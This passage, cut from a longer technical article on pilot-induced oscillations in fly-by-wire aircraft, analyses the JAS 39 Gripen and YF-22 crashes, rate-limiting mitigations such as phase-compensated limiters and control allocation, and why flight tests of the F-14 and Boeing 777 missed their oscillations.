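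With this procedure, the pilot gave up some control over where the vehicle landed. The Shuttle had no engine thrust during landing, and below about 2,000 feet it had no active means of correcting its energy. If it glided better than expected, it would land too fast or too far along the runway. This happened on the early orbital flights because the ratio of lift to drag at low speed was higher than engineers had predicted, and both touchdown point and speed varied. The procedure depended on a long runway and on accurate predictions of the glide, which NASA later improved with flight data. The procedure also left the delay in place. Teper and colleagues had analysed the planned orbital configuration, without the filter, and found it no less prone to oscillation than *Enterprise*. A gust or a late correction could still make the landing demanding.

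Recordings from six orbital landings indicate that pilots did adopt the new priorities. *Space Shuttle Flying Qualities and Criteria Assessment* (Myers, Johnston and McRuer, 1987) found that pilots attended more to sink rate and speed at touchdown than to position on the runway. Their techniques for levelling off varied widely. Some corrected the pitch attitude almost continuously as they neared the ground, while others made a single well-timed stick movement and let the vehicle settle with hardly any feedback control.

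## The JAS 39 Gripen, 1989 and 1993: when saturation disables the stabilising computer

The JAS 39 Gripen is a small Swedish fighter, built by Saab, with an airframe that is unstable without its flight computer. If a gust raises the nose of a stable aircraft, the airflow tends to push it back down. On the Gripen the airflow pushes the nose further up, too quickly for a pilot to notice and correct. The computer therefore moves the control surfaces constantly to keep the aircraft stable. Designers accept the instability because it lets them reduce drag and improve performance. The aircraft feels stable to the pilot as long as the surfaces can move as far and as fast as the computer commands.

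Two Gripens crashed within five years of the type's first flight. In *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, attributed both crashes to deficiencies in the control system.

### The landing at Linköping, 1989

The first prototype flew on 9 December 1988. On 2 February 1989, the Saab test pilot Lars Rådeström was landing it in very gusty wind at the end of its sixth flight. It began to swing violently from side to side and he tried to abandon the landing, according to *The Gripen*, a history of the aircraft by the Swedish aviation museum Aeroseum. *Haveri med JAS 39 Gripen* (1989), a notice to FFV Aerotech's staff, reported the same day that the aircraft had touched down on the runway, yawed and turned over. Rådeström survived with a broken elbow and minor injuries. Gusts close to the ground are difficult for such an aircraft because the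 pilot and the stabilising computer both need large, quick surface movements at the same time.

The control system was a known problem before the first crash in 1989. A parliamentary commission later concluded that the government should have described the system's problems to Parliament more clearly in the years before the crash, according to FV-nytt's *JAS-kommissionens rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994). After the crash, investigators criticised the unclear division of roles between test pilots, test engineers and system designers. This had improved by 1993, but Statens haverikommission still found that very few people understood the system in depth. Its designers therefore had to help check it, and others tended to defer to them rather than question their work.

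### The display over Stockholm, 1993

The second crash, at the Stockholm Water Festival on 8 August 1993, involved the same pilot and the first production Gripen, which the Swedish air force had received two months earlier. He had flown about 50 displays in the type. The organisers wanted level turns and gentle climbs and saw no need to show the aircraft's maximum performance, and the planners rated the risk as low.

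The Gripen was flying at about 300 km/h near the end of a slow left-hand circle. Its angle of attack, the angle between its long axis and the oncoming air, had averaged 21.7° in the turn, slightly above the display's limit of 20°. According to the board's reconstruction, the pilot briefly moved the stick fully to the right to roll level and pushed it forward at the same time. After about 20° of roll he commanded the opposite roll, but the aircraft continued about 20° past wings-level. As he corrected this, the nose rose unexpectedly and he pushed the stick forward again.

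The aircraft now swung in roll and pitch together. After two swings it was banked 35° to the right with its nose 7° below the horizon. The pilot had pulled the stick back just before this, and the nose then reared up to a very steep angle at low speed. He ejected unhurt. The Gripen stayed stalled in the same attitude until it hit a cycle path on the island of Långholmen. About 15 people reported injuries, and one woman spent around three weeks in hospital with burns.

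The behaviour of the control surfaces explains the sequence. In an account that the National Research Council quotes, Kullberg and Elgcrona of Saab write that the first roll command drove the surfaces to their deflection limit and, shortly afterwards, to their rate limit. The aircraft rolled further than the pilot expected, so he reversed the stick. The reversal demanded the maximum deflection and the maximum speed together, which took the surfaces deep into rate limiting, and the inner stabilising loops stopped working. The effective delay between a pitch movement of the stick and the resulting pitch acceleration rose from less than 100 milliseconds to around 800. The pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. (The same account says that nobody on the ground came to harm, which the board's list of injuries contradicts.)

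A delay of 800 milliseconds leaves a pilot almost no useful way to control the aircraft. The pilot's own reaction time adds 0.2 seconds, bringing the total to about 1 second. In the crossover model, a loop with that delay keeps a phase margin of at least 30° only if the crossover frequency is about 1 radian per second or lower. One cycle at that frequency lasts about 6 seconds, which is longer than the whole event.

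### One set of surfaces, two sources of commands

On the Gripen, as on the Shuttle, the same surfaces carry out both the pilot's pitch and roll commands and the computer's stabilising corrections. The Swedish board described the requirement as allowing pilot and stabiliser to work simultaneously without conflict. The two sets of commands add together until the surfaces reach a limit. Movement used for one is then unavailable to the other, and the functions can become, in the National Research Council's words, "competitive rather than cooperative". A violent roll command can therefore take away movement that the computer needs to hold the nose steady. The board listed the unexpected pitching motion during the roll command among the surprises that the complicated control laws had produced.

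A very simple model shows why this is so much worse on an unstable airframe. Let x be how far the nose has strayed from its intended position and δ the deflection of a control surface:

dx/dt = a·x − b·δ

The term a·x is the airframe's own tendency to stray further, and b·δ is the correction from the surface. Without any correction, x doubles every 0.69/a seconds. Now suppose that the surface can move no faster than V, and let r stand for dx/dt, the speed at which the nose is straying. Differentiating once more gives the rate of change of that speed:

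dr/dt = a·r − b·(dδ/dt)

The most a stabiliser can do is move the surface at full speed in the right direction, which makes the last term b·V. The straying slows down only if a·r is smaller than this, so recovery requires

r < b·V/a

Above that value, the nose moves away faster and faster even though the surface is moving at full speed in the right direction. The deflection limit adds a second condition, that the surface's effect at full deflection must exceed a·x. Neither condition arises on a stable airframe, because a is negative.

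The pilot's commands affect this threshold through V. If a manoeuvre uses three quarters of the surface's speed, the stabiliser has a quarter left and can only stop a drift a quarter as fast as before. Releasing the stick gives the stabiliser the full speed again, but that is not enough if r has already passed b·V/a. If the pilot's last command left the surface deflected the wrong way, the surface also adds to r until the stabiliser can bring it back. A Gripen pilot who lets go therefore depends on a computer that may have run out of surface movement, whereas the T-38 pilot in 1960 could rely on a stable airframe.

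Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues (2017), in *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, found a similar problem in a fuller model of an unstable aircraft, whose elevator could move at no more than 10° per second. With their figures, a deviation would double about every 1.5 seconds without the stabiliser. The stabiliser moved the elevator 0.35° for each degree of angle of attack, which is enough to make small deviations die out. With the pilot's input set to zero, they still found a sustained oscillation that passed through an angle of attack of about 32°. Mathematicians call such an oscillation hidden because a simulation that starts near steady flight settles down and never reveals it. Reaching it takes a large disturbance, which the pilot's own commands can provide. The model is not of the Gripen, and it treats the aerodynamic forces as proportional to the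 angle of attack, which is doubtful at 32°. It does show that "let go and wait" is not a safe general rule for an unstable aircraft.

Letting go of the controls did end the oscillation in another case of competing functions. A Tornado, a European strike aircraft, was following the terrain at low level when its pilot misread two autopilot actions, switched the autopilot off and countered them. The tail surfaces reached their rate limit. Because the control system gave pitch priority over roll, the pilot's roll commands did not get through, and the aircraft oscillated in both pitch and roll. The National Research Council reports that the pilot let go only by accident, while feeling along the panel for a switch.

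### An oscillation that ended as a divergence

The National Research Council used the Stockholm crash as its main example of an "ultimately non-oscillatory" event. Kullberg and Elgcrona describe a roll PIO, and the Swedish board counted two swings, but the oscillation ended when the nose rose and did not come back, rather than growing until it destroyed the aircraft. The simple model behaves the same way once r exceeds b·V/a.

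The committee placed non-oscillatory events in Category III, where the dynamics change during the event. The Gripen fits this category because the pilot began the roll in a stabilised aircraft and within seconds was flying one whose stabilising computer had little effect. Methods that look for oscillation at a particular frequency may miss this kind of failure. The committee focused mainly on oscillations because it understood divergences less well.

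### No warning of the limit

In an older aircraft, handling deteriorates gradually near a limit, and the pilot can notice this through the stick, the noise and the vibration. Statens haverikommission called the Gripen's characteristics binary in principle, because the aircraft behaved normally until it became uncontrollable without warning. The stick was small and had a simple spring. Nothing restricted how far or how fast the pilot could move it within its stops, and it transmitted no force from the control surfaces. Because it stood in the centre of the cockpit, the pilot's forearm met it at an angle, and flight-test records already contained notes that roll commands could unintentionally affect pitch.

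Saab intended the software to make such cues unnecessary. A limiting function would keep the aircraft within safe values whatever the pilot did with the stick, an idea called carefree manoeuvring. This function was unfinished in August 1993, and a supplement to the pilot's manual warned against relying on it alone. The manual did not mention that repeated large stick movements could make the aircraft pitch up and stall.

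The test programme had a warning light for rate limiting, which was meant to come on once the surfaces had been moving at full speed for a certain time, so that the pilot would reduce the inputs. But Saab had delayed every warning by about one second to prevent false alarms from some sensors, without analysing how the delay would affect each warning. The delay was long relative to the event, which lasted 5.9 seconds.

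Saab had also studied rate limiting in a simulator, increasing the turbulence until pilots moved the stick enough to reach the limit. Handling deteriorated quickly. When the wing surfaces were at their rate limit for more than about 2% of the task on average, pilots rated the aircraft worse than 8 on the Cooper-Harper scale, meaning that keeping control took very great effort. The pilots also rated the aircraft's tendency to oscillate, but Saab's report drew no conclusions about PIO. The board plotted those ratings against the amount of rate limiting to show that the data allowed such conclusions.

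The same tests gave a reason to distrust the simulator. Saab compared three pilots' landings in the aircraft and in the simulator, in similar turbulence. Its measure of stick activity was 14 in flight and 10 in the simulator for the first pilot, 24 and 7 for the second, and 11 and 2 for the third. The simulator had no motion, a simple outside view and none of the stress of a real landing. Three pilots is a small sample, but the difference agrees with NASA's experience with the Shuttle. It matters more for an aircraft that is safe only below a certain level of stick activity. The board noted that manufacturers had validated earlier generations of aircraft mainly in flight, but validated the Gripen's generation by simulation on the ground.

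### Phase-compensated rate limiters

Saab's engineers treated the problem as one of timing. The Gripen's software already limited the speed of commands before they reached the hydraulic actuators, to keep the actuators from saturating. But a limiter in software adds the same phase lag as one in hardware. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives 45° as the typical phase margin of a control system for a modern unstable fighter. The limiter alone adds that much lag once the command's peak speed is about 2.2 times the limit, according to the formula for a fully saturated surface.

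A phase-compensated limiter shortens the time for which the surface keeps moving the old way after the command has turned back. *Method and Apparatus for Phase Compensation in a Vehicle Control System* (2002), a patent published by the European Patent Office, describes a loop built round an ordinary limiter. If u is the original command, x the signal that enters the limiter and y the limited output, then

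x = u − F·(x − y)

where F is a stable filter. While the command is slow, x and y are equal, the filter has nothing to act on, and the command passes through unchanged. When y starts to fall behind, the filter subtracts more and more from the command, so x stays close to y. As soon as u turns back, x drops below y and the surface reverses.

Suppose the limit is 20° per second. The command rises from zero to 20° in half a second and returns to zero just as fast. This example uses the filter F(s) = 10/(s + 1), chosen only to show the effect.

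| | Ordinary limiter | Phase-compensated limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the surface reverses | 0.17 s | 0.04 s |
| Greatest deflection of the surface | 13.3° | 10.8° |
| Time to come within 0.5° of zero after the command has returned there | 0.31 s | 0.05 s |

The surface deflects somewhat less but moves in the right direction sooner. This is usually better for a stabilising loop, because a late correction can make a swing worse.

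The drawback is greater when the command does not reverse. If the command rose to 20° and stayed there, the compensated surface in this example would still be about 5° short when a surface with an ordinary limiter had reached the target, and it would close the gap slowly. Engineers call this shortfall a temporary bias and have to choose a filter that keeps it small. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports that such limiters can recover a large percentage of the phase lost to rate limiting, with minimal temporary bias after rapid reversals of the command. A PIO consists of reversals, so it is a favourable case for these limiters.

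*A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) proposes reducing the drawbacks of phase compensation in normal flight by keeping it off while control commands are relatively small. The proposal is for large aircraft, where oversized actuators and hydraulics would add a lot of weight and cost. But switching the compensation on adds another change in the aircraft's behaviour just when the pilot is making the largest inputs.

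Phase compensation cannot make the surface move faster, so the threshold b·V/a does not change, and an unstable aircraft already drifting faster than this will still diverge. The compensation helps earlier, by preventing the late reversals that let the drift build up. Engineers have tended to tune these limiters case by case, without a general guarantee that the whole loop will remain stable.

### Control allocation

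A phase-compensated limiter corrects individual commands. Another approach works one step earlier, at control allocation, where the software divides the demanded pitch, roll and yaw accelerations among the available surfaces. Yildiz and Kolmanovsky's *A Control Allocation Technique to Recover From Pilot-Induced Oscillations (CAPIO)* describes one such method. An ordinary allocator tries to match the demanded acceleration as closely as possible. CAPIO also tries to minimise the phase shift, so that the aircraft's acceleration rises and falls in step with the demand even when it cannot reach the same size. Like Saab's limiter, CAPIO accepts a smaller response to improve the timing, but it can use all the surfaces together.

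*Implementation of CAPIO for Composite Adaptive Control of Cross-Coupled Unstable Aircraft*, by Yildiz and Kolmanovsky, describes the application closest to the Gripen. They applied CAPIO to an unstable aircraft in which motion about one axis disturbs another. The controller was adaptive, so it changed its own parameters during operation.

CAPIO requires much more computation than a filter round a limiter. It solves a constrained optimisation problem at every controller update, and the solver works by repeated approximation, so its running time can vary. In *Real-Time Optimization for use in a Control Allocation System*, Leonard adapted a standard solver for a simulated short take-off and landing transport aircraft. The solver finished in time reliably enough to support three weeks of runs with pilots.

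NASA tested the method with pilots in its Vertical Motion Simulator, as Acosta, Yildiz and colleagues describe in *Piloted Evaluation of a Control Allocation Technique to Recover from Pilot-Induced Oscillations*. They were mainly interested in energy-efficient aircraft, whose designers would like to use slower actuators and would therefore meet rate limits more often. The three weeks of runs are good evidence that the optimisation can keep up with a pilot, but weaker evidence about how well it would stop a severe PIO in flight, because in the Shuttle research the same simulator had produced noticeably milder oscillation ratings than a real aircraft.

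## The YF-22, 1992: an automatic mode change that altered the aircraft's sensitivity

The Gripen's response changed because its pilot's commands had saturated the control surfaces, whereas the YF-22's changed after its pilot raised the landing gear, a routine action unrelated to steering. The YF-22 was a fly-by-wire prototype for the F-22, a US Air Force fighter, and could tilt its engine nozzles to help raise or lower the nose (thrust vectoring). On 25 April 1992, it hit the runway at Edwards Air Force Base a few seconds after the pilot raised the gear. Raising the gear had automatically switched the flight computers to a different control law, the rule that converts stick movements into commands for the aircraft. This made the aircraft much more sensitive to the stick.

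### Two low passes

The pilot, Thomas Morgenfeld of Lockheed, was returning from a test flight and made two low passes over the runway for a photo session. The National Research Council reports that on the first pass he selected military power, the highest engine setting without afterburner, raised the gear and climbed away normally. On the second, he lit the afterburners. When he raised the gear, at about 40 feet (12 metres), the nose began to swing up and down. After four or five oscillations the aircraft hit the runway. Morgenfeld got out safely once it had stopped, but the crash destroyed the aircraft.

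*Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash* (Dornheim, 1992), an *Aviation Week* article summarising the Air Force's investigation, gives a more detailed account. (A member of a pilots' forum reposted the article in 2018.) The oscillation began about one second after Morgenfeld moved the gear handle, and the aircraft hit the ground 7.5 seconds later. It then slid 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) in flames.

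The flight recording shows an oscillation of about 0.67 hertz, or one cycle every 1.5 seconds. The horizontal tail moved about ±20° and the nozzles about ±14°. Neither reached its deflection limit, but both reached their rate limits, which were 60° per second for the tail and 40° per second for the nozzles. If they had always moved at those rates, the tail would have swung about ±22° and the nozzles about ±15° at this frequency. So both were moving at or near full speed for almost the whole cycle, whereas the Shuttle's elevons had probably been at their rate limit for only part of each cycle.

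Morgenfeld did not know he was in a PIO. He felt a slight bob and then a strong nose-down pitch, and he thought something had broken, although he saw no warning lights. He took the engines out of afterburner, because using it was the one thing he knew he had done differently on this pass. The investigators later found no malfunction and judged the afterburner irrelevant, because it added only 14% to the engines' pitching effect. When Morgenfeld saw the recordings several days later, he was extremely surprised at how much forward stick he had used. The stick could move only 0.26 inches (7 millimetres) forward and 0.52 inches (13 millimetres) back, so even a full-scale input was a very small hand movement.

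### What the gear handle changed

At low speed, the position of the YF-22's stick commanded a pitch rate. With the stick centred, the command was zero and the aircraft was supposed to hold its attitude. The software had three curves for converting stick position into pitch rate. The gentlest applied with the gear down, a steeper one with the gear up and thrust vectoring off, and the steepest with the gear up and vectoring on. Putting the gear handle down automatically disabled vectoring. If the pilot had left vectoring selected, raising the gear therefore took the aircraft straight from the gentlest curve to the steepest. Dornheim gives the commands at the two extremes of the stick, for an airspeed of 205 knots:

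| | Full forward stick | Full aft stick |
|---|---|---|
| Gear down | 2.6° per second, nose down | 5.25° per second, nose up |
| Gear up, vectoring on | 10.5° per second, nose down | 17.1° per second, nose up |

The designers had optimised the vectoring control laws for high angles of attack at high altitude, and they made the nose-down gradient steep so that a pilot could recover quickly from angles beyond the stall. They had not designed or analysed these laws for low, slow flight. The steep gradient mattered more than the nozzles, since Dornheim reports that the aircraft would still have been prone to PIO with the nozzles disconnected if it had kept the same gains.

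On the second pass, Morgenfeld held the stick fully forward for about 0.2 seconds just as he raised the gear. The command for that stick position jumped from 2.6° to 10.5° per second nose-down. To keep such jumps from jerking the control surfaces, a software function that engineers called a sump added an equal and opposite bias, in this case about 8° per second nose-up, and removed it gradually over four seconds. While the stick stayed forward, the jump and the bias cancelled. When Morgenfeld released the stick, its own command fell to zero, but most of the bias remained. This left a nose-up command of 6° to 7° per second, more than full aft stick would have given him a moment earlier. The aircraft also had some nose-up trim.

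He countered the unexpected rise by pushing the stick fully forward for 0.3 seconds. A push of that length commands a pitch change of less than 1° under the old curve but about 3° under the new one. The control surfaces reached their rate limits, and the oscillation began.

If the stick had been centred when the gear came up, both curves would have commanded zero pitch rate, so there would have been no jump or bias. The first pass supports this reading. Morgenfeld had raised the gear with vectoring selected two minutes before the accident, and the go-around was smooth. Apart from the afterburner, the investigators singled out one difference, the position of the stick when he moved the gear handle.

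### Command gain shaping

The YF-22's curves were nonlinear. Designers of almost all fly-by-wire aircraft vary the gradient between stick and command, a practice called command gain shaping. The gradient is usually shallow near the centre and steeper further out, as with the Shuttle's stick, so the gain of the loop depends on how far the pilot moves the stick.

Suppose that the gradient is K up to a stick deflection a, and 3K beyond it. If the pilot moves the stick to an amplitude A greater than a, the command is

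K·a + 3K·(A − a)

Dividing this by A gives the effective gain at that amplitude:

effective gain = K·(3 − 2a/A)

At A = a this is K. At twice that deflection it is 2K, and for very large movements it approaches 3K. A loop with the typical gain margin of 1.5 becomes unstable when 3 − 2a/A reaches 1.5, which happens at A = 4a/3, a third beyond the breakpoint. A larger error, calling for a larger stick movement, is therefore enough to make the loop unstable, even if the pilot reacts no more strongly to a given error.

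This example comes from the National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997), which describes a tripling of the gradient as moderate. For a gradient that steepens by a factor r and a gain margin m, the same algebra puts the threshold at

A/a = (r − 1)/(r − m)

Doubling the gradient puts the threshold at 2a, and quadrupling it lowers the threshold to 1.2a. If the gradient steepens by less than the gain margin, the shaping alone cannot make the loop unstable.

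These formulas somewhat overstate the effect because they compare peak command with peak stick movement. A stick moving sinusoidally spends part of each cycle in the shallow region near the centre. Averaging over the whole cycle, as engineers usually do for such nonlinear elements, raises the threshold in the example from 1.33a to about 1.6a.

### From higher gain to rate limiting

With gain shaping, the pilot reaches the higher gain by moving the stick further, whereas a mode change can raise the gain while the stick stays still. The YF-22's software combined the two by replacing one shaped curve with a steeper one. Taking other factors into account, the investigators calculated that raising the landing gear made the aircraft between 23% and 155% more sensitive, depending on the commanded pitch rate.

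If the gain margin was 1.5 before the mode change, a 23% increase in gain would leave the loop stable with a margin of about 1.2, while a 155% increase would put the gain at 1.7 times the stability limit. This example is only illustrative because nobody measured Morgenfeld's margin, but it shows how the same mode change could pass unnoticed with one set of stick movements and destabilise the loop with another.

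The higher gain also made rate limiting more likely, because the same stick movement commanded faster tail movement. The National Research Council notes that, just before the PIO, relatively small stick movements brought the tail close to its rate limit. In the committee's general illustration, a pilot near that limit can lose a phase margin of 25° by moving the stick 10% to 20% further. Raising the gear could increase the demand on the tail by much more than that with no further stick movement.

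By Dornheim's account, the surfaces added another 0.3 seconds of lag to the loop once they were at their limits. At the recorded frequency, this is about 72° of phase lag. A loop with more delay oscillates more slowly. Consistent with this, the investigators measured a period of 1.1 seconds early in the oscillation and 1.85 seconds in a later analysis of the developed motion. The National Research Council's figure of 1.5 seconds falls between them. The aircraft had also stopped following its commands closely. Its nose dropped at up to 26° per second, about two and a half times the rate that full forward stick commanded at 205 knots.

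The National Research Council names the change in gradient as the basic trigger, and the order of events supports this, since the surfaces began to saturate only after the gear handle had moved. It is harder to say how severe the oscillation would have been without rate limiting, which the investigators held largely responsible for the oscillations they saw in a simulator. The event fits Category III because the aircraft's dynamics changed partway through, but it also involved rate limiting, the main feature of Category II. A gentler gradient would have been the better fix because it would have reduced the added lag, the unexpected gain and the sump's bias. A faster tail would have reduced only the lag.

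### Whether anyone could have predicted it

After the accident, the review team tried to recreate the event in ground simulators without motion. The National Research Council reports that the piloted simulations could not reproduce it. Dornheim describes simulator runs that did produce a severe oscillation, although in a different task. The pilot started with the nose 14° above the horizon and tried to capture an attitude of 10° using the steep curve. Aggressive attempts always led to a large, undamped oscillation with a period of 1.4 seconds, close to the period in flight. With gentler inputs, the pilot captured the attitude easily. If the pilot let go of the stick during a large oscillation, it died out quickly, but Morgenfeld could hardly have done this at 40 feet.

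The two accounts probably differ because of the task. A simulated go-around gives the pilot no strong reason to make tight corrections, and a pilot who already knows what happened is unlikely to be startled by it. NASA likewise found that ordinary simulated landings of the Shuttle did not reveal a problem that appeared in close formation flying. The simulator could show that the YF-22 was susceptible, but not how a routine go-around would trigger the oscillation.

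Engineers also disagreed about what the standard handling criteria would have shown. After the crash, the investigators and the aircraft's designers each ran linear analyses. They broke the recordings down by frequency to find how pitch attitude responded to the stick, and applied methods that look for excessive phase lag. One of these, the Smith-Geddes criterion, assumes that a pilot in a PIO stops responding to the attitude he sees and responds instead to the acceleration he feels. (Ralph Smith, the consultant behind the criterion, is not the NASA engineer who analysed the Shuttle's oscillation.) The analyses indicated that the YF-22 might have been susceptible to PIO at low altitude with vectoring on.

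The objection is that a frequency analysis of this kind assumes the aircraft behaves linearly, and the accident data did not adequately support that assumption. Their coherence, a measure of how much of the output a linear response to the input can explain, was unsatisfactory because the surfaces were rate-limited and the pilot's inputs were themselves nonlinear. An analysis of the accident recording can also be circular. The investigators found a total lag of 0.55 seconds around the loop early in the oscillation, exactly half of its 1.1-second period, and took this as a sign of extreme susceptibility. But the lag around the loop is half a cycle in any steady oscillation of this kind, so the match only describes an oscillation that was already happening.

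Data from before the accident are a better test of Smith's method. The investigators applied it to four earlier go-arounds with vectoring on, none of which had ended in an oscillation. It predicted a moderate PIO if the pilot tried to track pitch angle closely. This suggests that a linear analysis could have given a useful warning about the steep curve, even though it could not have predicted the effect of raising the gear with the stick forward. The National Research Council's *Findings and Recommendations* (1997) lists the Smith-Geddes criterion among several useful tools for Category I, which does not include events that depend on a mode change.

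David Moorhouse, who headed the engineering evaluation for the Air Force, similarly told *Aviation Week* that engineers can predict whether an aircraft is susceptible to PIO, but not when one will occur. He also said that designers typically did not check for PIO, particularly when they expected the aircraft to handle well. The four smooth go-arounds would not have been much reassurance, because even if one go-around in five led to a PIO, four in a row would pass without incident about 41% of the time.

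### A restriction with no agreed reason

According to the National Research Council, the test procedures required thrust vectoring to be off at low altitude because nobody had designed or analysed the control laws for those conditions, but the flight test team did not comply.

Dornheim reports that the breached restriction, which called for vectoring to be off for landing, appeared only on the test card, the list of instructions for a particular flight, and not in the flight manual or the formal operating limits. The two lead flight test engineers said that the instruction was left over from earlier testing, when it had protected against a failure of the vectoring system close to the ground. The system had since proved reliable, and they would have deleted the instruction if asked. The flight control engineers thought that vectoring should be off at low altitude for flight control reasons,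 but they had never made this an operating limit because they knew of no specific danger. Some people in the programme did not know that the instruction existed.

The engineers who wanted to drop the restriction judged the hardware correctly, since the vectoring system did not fail. But the same switch selected the steep stick curve. The restriction had been preventing a problem it was not written to address, and the reliability of the nozzles was no evidence about that problem.

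### Why a harmless mode change can become a trigger

The danger came in the first seconds after the switch between stick curves, when the pilot was still using movements that suited the old one. Neither curve was dangerous by itself. Pilots flew approaches on the gentle curve, and in the simulator they could use the steep one without trouble by making smaller, smoother inputs. Moorhouse noted that pilots tend to move a sidestick in short, full-deflection pulses, more than they do a long-travel centre stick. This technique is reasonable when full forward stick lowers the nose at only 2.6° per second, but after the switch the same pulse commands a violent 10.5° per second.

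Morgenfeld moved the gear handle himself, so the mode change was not hidden from him in the ordinary sense. But he could tell how the stick's effect had changed only from the aircraft's motion. A light announcing the new mode would have added little to what he knew from moving the handle. Pilots can use such a warning only if they know the new sensitivity well enough to adjust before making the next correction.

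Designers change modes automatically because a single control law is a compromise, and separate laws can suit each phase of flight better. In some aircraft, for example, the stick normally commands a change in flight path but switches to commanding elevator position for landing, which makes the touchdown feel more conventional. The National Research Council warned that such switches can depend on many conditions, some of which the pilot may not know or understand. Pilots then build their own working model of the system from ordinary flights, and that model may fail in an unusual situation. The number of possible switches grows with the number of modes. Even the YF-22's three curves allowed six switches, and the effect of each also depended on the stick's position at the time.

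Smoothing the switch does not necessarily solve this. The sump kept the control surfaces from jumping, and without it the nose would have pitched down sharply at 40 feet, but the sensitivity still changed at once. Software that waited for the stick to return to the centre before switching would have avoided the nose-up bias, but the pilot's next full push forward would still have commanded four times the pitch rate he was used to.

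## Oscillations that testing missed: the F-14, the Boeing 777 and the Airbus A320

Unlike the YF-22's test team, the team that tested a backup flight control module for the F-14, a US Navy fighter, expected pilot-induced oscillations and planned its flights around that risk, but was still surprised when one occurred. The backup module could move the stabilators (the tail surfaces that control pitch) at only 10° per second instead of 35°. The Navy particularly wanted to know whether pilots could still refuel in the air and land on a ship.

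### The F-14's approach to a tanker

To refuel, the pilot flies up behind a tanker and pushes a probe into a basket at the end of a trailing hose. The test team knew that rate limiting might cause an oscillation, so it checked the handling at shorter and shorter distances before attempting contact. According to the team's account, which the National Research Council quotes, the aircraft earned the best of the three military handling grades down to about 5 feet (1.5 metres) from the basket.

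The trouble began as soon as the probe made contact. The pilot immediately cut the engines to idle and extended the speedbrakes, but the F-14 rose above the tanker's tail and banked to 90° before the probe came free. An aircraft photographing the test from 500 feet to one side had to swerve to avoid a collision.

A similar event on a later flight gave the team better data. The pilot's pitch inputs had tripled in the seconds before contact, and the team traced this to normal refuelling technique. A pilot holds formation by watching the tanker's fuselage until the probe is 2 or 3 feet from the basket, then watches the basket. The pilot must now be precise to within inches instead of feet, so pilot gain rises abruptly.

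Suppose, as an invented example, that the pilot's corrections swing the stabilators 3° either way at 3 radians per second. Their peak speed is 9° per second, just under the limit of 10° per second, so the limit adds no lag. If the pilot's inputs triple, the commanded swings grow to 9° either way and require a peak speed of 27° per second. By the formula for a saturated surface, the stabilators then lag by about 54°. With the original limit of 35° per second, they would still have followed the commands exactly.

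Step-by-step testing works when handling deteriorates gradually, because each step then gives some warning about the next. In this example, the added lag is zero at every step but the last. The team also changed the wrong variable by reducing the distance to the tanker in steps. Pilot gain depended on what the pilot was looking at, which changed only in the last few feet.

The danger also arises only in a narrow range of conditions. In the committee's worked example, based on the crossover model, the onset of rate limiting makes the loop unstable only if the phase margin is already below 20°. An attentive pilot in a demanding task keeps a margin of about 25°, so losing more than about 5° leaves the loop vulnerable to rate limiting. The committee thought this sensitivity helped explain why simulations and even flight tests often fail to find such oscillations.

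The National Research Council therefore recommended an "active and aggressive search" for these tendencies. A gradual build-up still makes sense, because starting with contact would have been reckless, but good results at a distance are weak evidence of how the aircraft will handle during contact. Testers can study that more safely with a task that demands similar precision, such as having the pilot track a small aiming point while well clear of the tanker.

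### The Boeing 777's landings

Boeing used an artificial task of this kind on the 777, a fly-by-wire airliner, but only after an oscillation had occurred. On 24 July 1994, during the 35th landing of the test programme, the speedbrakes (wing panels that reduce lift) deployed automatically after touchdown, making the aircraft sink and its nose drop. The pilot pulled back quickly, the nose rose too far, and the pilot pushed forward. The cycle repeated twice more before the other pilot intervened and the nose wheel reached the runway.

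The oscillation had a period of about 2.5 seconds. The elevators swept through about 55° in each direction at 40° to 45° per second, so they were moving at full speed for almost the whole cycle. A similar event occurred later that day, after the crew deployed the speedbrakes by hand.

Engineers adjusted the timing of the speedbrakes to soften the plunge. This weakened the trigger, but a different upset might have set off the same oscillation, so they also investigated why the aircraft was susceptible. They asked a pilot to land, keep the nose wheel off the runway, and aggressively capture and hold a chosen pitch attitude. In the aircraft's normal control mode, a small oscillation developed and made precise capture extremely difficult, but in a simpler backup mode the task was much easier and no oscillation appeared.

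The main difference between the modes was an integrator acting on the gap between the commanded and measured response. It removes small lasting errors, but it also keeps pushing in the original direction after the pilot reverses a command. Suppose the integrator moves the elevator as much as the direct path from the control column does at the oscillation frequency. Because the integrator's part lags by 90°, the combined movement is 41% larger than the direct part and lags it by 45°. If the integrator's contribution is reduced to three eighths of the direct path's, the increase falls to 7% and the lag to 21°.

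Boeing made a reduction of this size, cutting the gain at touchdown from 8.0 to 3.0. The real control law is more complicated than the example, but the National Research Council reports that the original version had the same two faults, too much elevator movement at low frequencies and too much lag. With the lower gain, a pilot captured attitudes of 7.5°, 6° and 5° in turn and had positive control throughout. The committee classed the landing event as Category II, in which a large upset had pushed an underlying Category I problem into rate limiting.

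Boeing's ground simulator, which had no motion, contained the same fault. Before the flight tests, engineers had assumed that it could not be used to judge landings realistically because it could not reproduce their urgency. When pilots later flew the attitude-tracking task in it, they worked harder and were less accurate, but they did not report a PIO. The committee concluded that a tight tracking task can replace much of the missing urgency, as formation flying had done in NASA's Shuttle simulations. The pilots' results suggest that testers should treat unexplained workload as a possible symptom, but they don't prove that Boeing would have recognised the fault in advance, because the pilots were by then flying a task known to reveal it.

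### How many pilots a test needs

The first five pilots to test the 777 all landed it without difficulty. This provides little reassurance, as the table shows. The table assumes that the pilots are a random sample and that each either provokes the oscillation or does not.

| Share of pilots who would provoke it | Chance that three pilots all miss it | Chance that five pilots all miss it | Pilots needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
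|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 29 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 14 |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 5 |

No test programme will use 59 pilots to look for one fault. A more demanding task or a deliberate trigger raises the share of pilots who would provoke the oscillation, so the test needs fewer pilots, as the lower rows of the table show. The assumption that the pilots are a random sample is also generous, because test pilots are more skilled than most of the people who will fly an airliner, and a smooth technique can hide a fault.

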